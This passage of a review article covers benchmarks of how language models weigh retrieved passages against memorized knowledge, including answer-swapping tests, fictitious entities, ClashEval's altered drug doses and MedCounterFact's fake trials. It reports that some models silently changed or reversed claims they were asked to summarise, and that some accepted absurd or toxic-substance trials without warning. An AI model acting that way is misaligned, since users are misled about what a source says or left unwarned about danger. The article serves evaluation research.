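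These sentences were invented, so they do not show how newer models treat real corrections. No one appears to have repeated the experiment by Kortukov and colleagues directly on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence from real retrieval concerns the opposite mistake. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that, on scientific questions, models given documents got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. Some of that loss could be luck, because the figure counts only questions that the models first answered correctly.

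Tests that use invented falsehoods therefore poorly estimate how often a model will reject an accurate update. They are more informative about a rarer situation, in which the passage contradicts something the model knows well. When the updates were accurate, the older models that Kortukov and colleagues tested seem to have had more trouble finding the right answer in the document than giving up the old one.

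### Entities that do not exist

A tester can remove memory as a cause by asking about things that no model has learned about. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer closed-book and wrote three versions of each:

- The supported version agrees with memory: "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights."
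- The contradicting version changes the answer, so that she fought for immigrants' rights.
- The imaginary version changes the name: "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights."

If *A* is a model's accuracy on each version, two differences separate the ways in which memory can affect it:

help from memory = *A*<sub>supported</sub> − *A*<sub>imaginary</sub>

cost of conflict = *A*<sub>imaginary</sub> − *A*<sub>contradicting</sub>

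All the models scored close to 100% on the supported and imaginary versions, so they could read these sentences. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%. GPT-4 also scored below 70% with one of two prompts, but was almost unaffected by the conflict with the other. The same model can therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on the wording of the prompt.

When Basmov and colleagues examined the errors on plain statements that contradicted memory, they found that 93% were refusals and only 7% gave the remembered answer. Their prompts allowed models to reply "None", so a model could respond without choosing between the statement and its memory. A tester who counted only remembered answers would have missed most of the effect of memory.

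Models also misread statements about imaginary entities, and memory cannot explain these errors because the models had nothing about the entities to remember. Basmov and colleagues made the statements hypothetical, for example by saying that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. This does not establish what the Zogloxians fought for, so the model should abstain. Every model did much worse on these sentences. In about 95% of ChatGPT's errors on statements that called for abstention, it answered as if the statement were a plain fact.

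Most models did better on hypothetical statements that contradicted their memorized knowledge, but partly because the conflict made them more likely to abstain, which happened to be correct.

These were single sentences, and the models date from 2023. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to longer texts and newer models. It used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. Ten fictitious versions of each article were made by replacing the names, numbers and dates in both text and questions. Rules kept each version consistent, so that, for example, the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties.

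All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. Tighidet and colleagues did not restrict the test to questions that a model had first answered correctly, so selecting lucky answers cannot explain these drops. They also found that models more often failed only on the fictitious version of a question than only on the real one.

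Some questions kept the same answer in both versions, which makes them similar to a control rewrite. On the reasoning questions among these, only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the fictitious text. Unfamiliar names and numbers alone therefore do not seem to make the texts much harder for most models.

When models failed on the fictitious reasoning questions with changed answers, they gave the original factual answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that simple recall is not the main reason for the drop. This does not rule out recall in answer swapping, because their fictitious questions no longer name the real person or event and so contain little that could prompt the old answer. When the answer is swapped in a passage about the Forth Bridge, the question still names the bridge, which could prompt the model to recall the original answer.

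The drop also has two possible interpretations. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses a similar comparison between real and renamed entities and calls the difference the "knowledge advantage". A model with a large advantage may read poorly without help from memorized facts, or it may read well and gain extra points from them.

### Combining the passage with memory

Some questions require a model to accept one false statement and still use the rest of its knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to assume that Paris is in Italy but remember that the tower is in Paris.

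GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes, each with a premise that related to the model's knowledge in one of four ways. Guessing would score 50%.

| Premise | Example | Approximate accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
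| Contradicts memory | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, with GPT-5 near 100% |

Yamin and colleagues attribute the low scores to a failure to combine new information with existing knowledge. The results are harder to interpret than those from ordinary answer swapping, because the premise does not contain the full answer. A model could treat the premise that rain expands deserts as true and still not answer that heavy rain is good for cacti.

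A model can fail by ignoring the context or by overfitting to it. If a premise moves the Eiffel Tower to Italy and the question asks which country the tower is in, a model that ignores the context would answer "France". A model that overfits repeats whatever the premise mentions. It would correctly answer "Italy", but it would also answer "Canada" to the same question if the premise instead moved New York to Canada. Such a model would do well on an answer-swapping test, so a correct answer does not prove that a model understood the passage.

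To study how the habit develops, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts and then fine-tuned them on false premises. The models quickly learned to repeat the item in the premise, but never did well when the premise was irrelevant. When the researchers included such examples from the start of training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. These small models could therefore learn the task, and their difficulty came from when they saw the examples.

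## Whether the model should follow an altered passage

A reply can disagree with an altered passage because the passage is false. In the Baga Beach case, GPT-4 correctly placed the beach in North Goa, although the passage put it in South Goa. Yu and colleagues count this reply as a hallucination. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) scores answers against the facts, so it would count the same reply as correct.

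Neither ReEval's prompt nor ClashEval's standard prompt specifies whether the model should follow the passage or its memory when they conflict, so the prompts do not show which score is fair. ClashEval's standard prompt is "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question."

### Who chose the source

One reason to follow a passage is that it may contain information the model could not have learned in training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 a passage that named Elon Musk as the head of Twitter. The model answered Jack Dorsey, who held the job when its training data ended. A model that always answered from memory when a passage contradicted it would keep giving outdated answers. For private documents, such as a company's own rules, the model may have learned only what is usual elsewhere.

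A user may also want to know what a source claims, whether or not the claim is true. A lawyer who asks for the date in a contract needs that date even if it is a mistake. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) distinguish such requests from requests for advice, such as "should I drink bleach?", where they think a model should intervene. They argue that a model asked to report a document should not silently correct it, because silent corrections prevent the reader from judging the source.

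The case against following the passage is that it may be wrong or harmful. Zhou and colleagues assume that the passage is reliable, but acknowledge that retrieved text can contain errors. Wu and colleagues cite news reports from 2024 that Google's AI search summaries told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved false or satirical pages. People who use a search engine usually want a true answer and do not choose the pages it retrieves. The case for following the passage is stronger when people upload a document and ask about it, because they have chosen the source themselves.

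*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) states that the question of when a passage should override a model's memory is underexplored.

### Changing a value by degrees

Wu and colleagues tested how wrong a document has to be before a model rejects it. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then made several altered versions of each document:

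- They multiplied doses, sports records and numbers in the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10.
- They moved years forwards or backwards by up to a century.
- They replaced names and places with slight, significant and comical variants. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation in adults. The original document gives 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg.

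| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the most extreme values, but it also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its own answer than 45 mg is. A value's distance from the remembered answer therefore only roughly predicts whether a model will accept it.

The main results cover cases in which only one of the document and the model's closed-book answer was right. The table's first two columns of figures are for false documents, and the last is for documents that could correct the model's mistake.

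| Tested model (2024) | Adopted a false answer | Kept its correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o adopted almost twice as many errors. Some models are therefore better at telling good documents from bad ones, not just more suspicious of all documents. Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o. This is half of 60.8%, apparently because they calculated it as a share of all cases, including those where the document was right.

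Models followed the document less often when its altered value was further from the original. They also followed it less often when they were more confident in their own answer, measured by the average probability they gave to its words. When confidence was 10 points higher, the rate of following the document was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. The researchers did not vary confidence themselves, so something else about well-known facts could explain this trend.

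Wu and colleagues used the same probabilities to try to improve accuracy. For each question, they compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the difference in scale, and kept the answer in which the model was more confident. If their summary figures for GPT-4o are again half the true rates, its adoption of false answers fell from about 61% to 21%, but its rejection of corrections rose from about 4% to 17%. The method would therefore do more harm than good if, among documents that conflict with the model's own answer, correct ones outnumbered false ones by more than about three to one. They deliberately included many false documents, and warn that their error rates do not represent ordinary use.

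Scoring against the facts also requires correct reference answers. One of the published examples gives the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres as 49.45 seconds, which would mean a speed of about 200 metres per second. The test would mark a model wrong for correctly rejecting this figure.

FaithEval and ClashEval reward opposite behavior. GPT-4o lost points in FaithEval for rejecting false science passages and in ClashEval for accepting false documents, so making it more likely to follow the text it is given could raise its FaithEval score and lower its ClashEval score.

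### Clinical trials of toxic substances

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would accept dangerous or absurd evidence. They started with 203 questions that compare a medical treatment with an alternative, each with reports of real clinical trials. They then used GPT-5-mini to replace the treatment in both the question and the reports with an invented word, a real treatment for another condition, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 cases, including apparent trials of heroin, mustard gas and bowling balls.

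Nine models, among them GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, had to decide whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or whether the evidence was uncertain. Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments, but with the reports, they answered much the same way for both. A prompt telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with that prompt, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments.

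Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed anything odd. When the prompt included trial reports about toxic substances, up to 80% of the outputs showed no such sign. Some models noticed a problem but explained it away. One, for example, suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Mo and colleagues conclude that models "arguably overemphasize" faithfulness, though they say that following the passage is usually desirable. They do not prescribe how a model should respond to every false passage.

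The missing warnings support this conclusion better than the answers do. The questions are about what the studies show, so "higher" can be an accurate report of an absurd trial. The prompt also defined "uncertain" as weak or missing evidence, so no label fit trials that report a clear result but cannot be genuine. Following the evidence seems reasonable for the invented words, since a new drug's name also looks unfamiliar. But the models could have added a warning about heroin or mustard gas to their explanations, and they rarely did.

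Zahraei and colleagues found a different problem, in which models changed claims they had been asked to report. They built 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in whether they made a claim that models accept or one that conflicts with it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised them, it faithfully reported 99% of the accepted claims but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Across the models tested, this gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

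The gap also appeared when the researchers asked for a one-sentence answer from the document. For open models, it averaged 30.6 points on sensitive topics such as health misinformation and social bias, but only 0.5 points on matters of opinion. Some models refused to report a claim, while others reported the opposite without mentioning the change.

The two studies tested mostly different models, but their test material may also explain the difference. Zahraei and colleagues used documents that include familiar kinds of misinformation, which safety training teaches models to resist. When they left safety examples out of one model's training, that model reported sensitive claims more faithfully. A MedCounterFact case instead puts an odd noun into an otherwise genuine trial report, which may be harder for a model to recognise as misinformation.

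### In Bob's opinion

A tester can reduce this ambiguity by stating in the prompt whether the model should follow the passage. Zhou and colleagues proposed an opinion-based prompt, which attributes the passage to a speaker by introducing it with "Bob said" and adding "in Bob's opinion" to the question.

They reason that people can often answer a factual question from memory, but must read or hear someone's words to know their opinion. The wording also removes the conflict between faithfulness and truth. "The Forth Bridge opened in 1902" is false, but if Bob gives that date, it is true that, in Bob's opinion, the bridge opened in 1902.

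To test the wording, they replaced the answers in Natural Questions passages, using the method of Longpre and colleagues, and kept only questions that the model could answer from memory. The table shows GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio, which is lower when the model gave the original answer less often.

| Wording | No worked examples | Examples with true passages | Examples with altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
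| Ordinary question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| "In Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction to read the text | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Asking for Bob's opinion worked better than simply referring to the text, but worked examples with altered passages had a larger effect than any wording. Such examples show the model that it should give the passage's answer even when that answer is false. Examples with true passages made the model rely more on memory, perhaps because they do not show which source to prefer in a conflict. ReEval's worked examples for Natural Questions also came from unaltered data, which may be one reason they did not reliably help.

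Yu and colleagues tried this wording on ReEval's cases, and its effect varied between models and between the two kinds of passage. The table compares the wording with the ordinary prompt on Natural Questions, without worked examples, using unnormalised entailment scores.

| Tested model (2023) | Swapped answers, ordinary → Bob | Enriched passages, ordinary → Bob |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.29% → 82.51% | 68.39% → 58.25% |
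| PaLM | 74.71% → 79.20% | 66.76% → 58.75% |
| Claude 2 | 59.08% → 71.80% | 43.46% → 52.60% |
| Alpaca-7B | 56.65% → 58.75% | 42.79% → 42.65% |

The table leaves out ChatGPT because its published entailment score for swapped answers with the Bob wording is probably a misprint, since it is lower than the exact-match score. On enriched passages, ChatGPT's score fell from 61.78% to 50.38%.

All four models in the table improved on swapped answers, although GPT-4 gained only about one point. PaLM's gain may have another cause, since its ordinary prompt allowed it to ignore an irrelevant passage and the new prompt did not. The benefit was less consistent on RealtimeQA, where GPT-4's score on swapped answers fell from 88.59% to 86.89%.

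Memory might explain part of the fall on enriched passages. A remembered answer still counts as correct there, so wording that discourages the use of memory removes a source of correct answers. GPT-4 remembered the most answers and lost 10 points, while Alpaca-7B remembered the fewest and lost almost nothing. But Claude 2 remembered about as many as PaLM and gained 9 points, so memory cannot be the whole explanation.

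### One passage under three instructions

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) includes in each test case an instruction to answer from either the passage or the model's prior knowledge. For example, if the passage states that the capital of France is London and the question asks for the capital, the right answer is London under the first instruction and Paris under the second.

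The same approach works for the passage that dates the opening of the Forth Bridge to 1902 instead of 1890. The table shows how three possible replies fare under three instructions if the model remembers the true date.

| Instruction | "1902" | "1890" | "The passage gives 1902, but the bridge opened in 1890" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the text | Right | Wrong | Contains the right answer but breaks the instruction |
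| Answer truthfully, using the text as background | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Answer from the text and report any disagreement with what you know | Incomplete | Wrong | Right |

If the model has not memorized the date, it has no disagreement to report, so "1902" is a complete answer under the last instruction. Under an instruction to answer truthfully, "1902" is false but may be the best answer such a model can give. To score replies to either instruction fairly, the tester must first find out what the model has memorized. *Task Matters* does this by asking each question in several ways and keeping only the questions to which the model consistently gives the same answer.

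The same study shows that a passage can influence a model's answers even when the prompt tells it to ignore the passage, and that its memory can do so even when the prompt tells it to use only the passage. When told to answer from memory and ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its memory.

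Stronger instructions sometimes have little effect. Kochelka and colleagues had models turn lists of facts into sentences, then added an instruction to treat every fact as authoritative and avoid corrections and disclaimers. The average faithfulness score changed by only 0.012 on a five-point scale, although the larger models already scored close to 5 and had little room to improve. A few failures persisted. Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve every value exactly, but when the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote the real year, 1620.

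### Answering from the passage and flagging the doubt

For many users, the most helpful reply gives the passage's answer and mentions that it seems wrong. ReEval's prompt allows only an answer, so a model whose own answer differs from the passage's has to give one or the other.

Tests that allow longer replies differ in how they treat a reply that flags a doubt, such as "The passage gives 1902, but the bridge opened in 1890."

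| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact match, as in ReEval | Wrong, because of the extra words |
| The reply must mention the expected answer, as in FaithEval's science task | Right |
| The reply must give the passage's answer and leave out the original, as in ConFiQA | Wrong |
| Memorisation ratio, as used by Zhou and colleagues | Counts once as the substitute answer and once as the original |
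| Faithful report, as defined by Zahraei and colleagues | Probably wrong, because the correction is part of the report |

The memorisation ratio is especially misleading here because a model that gave both answers to every question would have a ratio of 50%, the same as a model that ignored the passage half the time.

Zahraei and colleagues accept a disclaimer if it is separate from an accurate report of the passage. An answer such as "The passage gives 1902. Note: other sources date the opening to 1890" would therefore pass. They fail an answer that weakens the claim, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "alleges", or that follows a partial summary with a correction.

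An instruction to be faithful can also discourage acceptable disclaimers. When these researchers told fifteen models not to add any knowledge, opinion or judgment, the median faithfulness score rose by 8.8 points, but five models did worse. Gemma 3 12B had often reported sensitive claims accurately and added a separate disclaimer. With the new instruction, its faithfulness on one group of these claims fell by 26.3 points.

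Model judges apply such rules unevenly. In an example from *Task Matters*, a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question asks whether a person can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the expected answer is yes. The tested model repeated the passage's advice, which implies yes, but GPT-4o, the judge, marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. That judgment was a mistake under the test's rules, although it would be safer than the reply for a person with toothache to follow.

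The judge's instructions can also depend on the task. The rubric in *Play Favorites* (2025) lets a model use its own knowledge unless the task implies that the answer must come from the text, but it always counts a clear contradiction of the text as unfaithful. Under that rubric, adding the names of the Forth Bridge's designers could be acceptable in an ordinary answer but not in a summary, while correcting the date to 1890 could count as unfaithful in both.

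A tester can score these judgments separately by asking for the passage's answer and any doubts in separate fields. Mo and colleagues take a similar approach, scoring a model's conclusion separately from its awareness that the treatment is implausible, so they can distinguish a model that reports a heroin trial with a warning from one that reports it without a warning.
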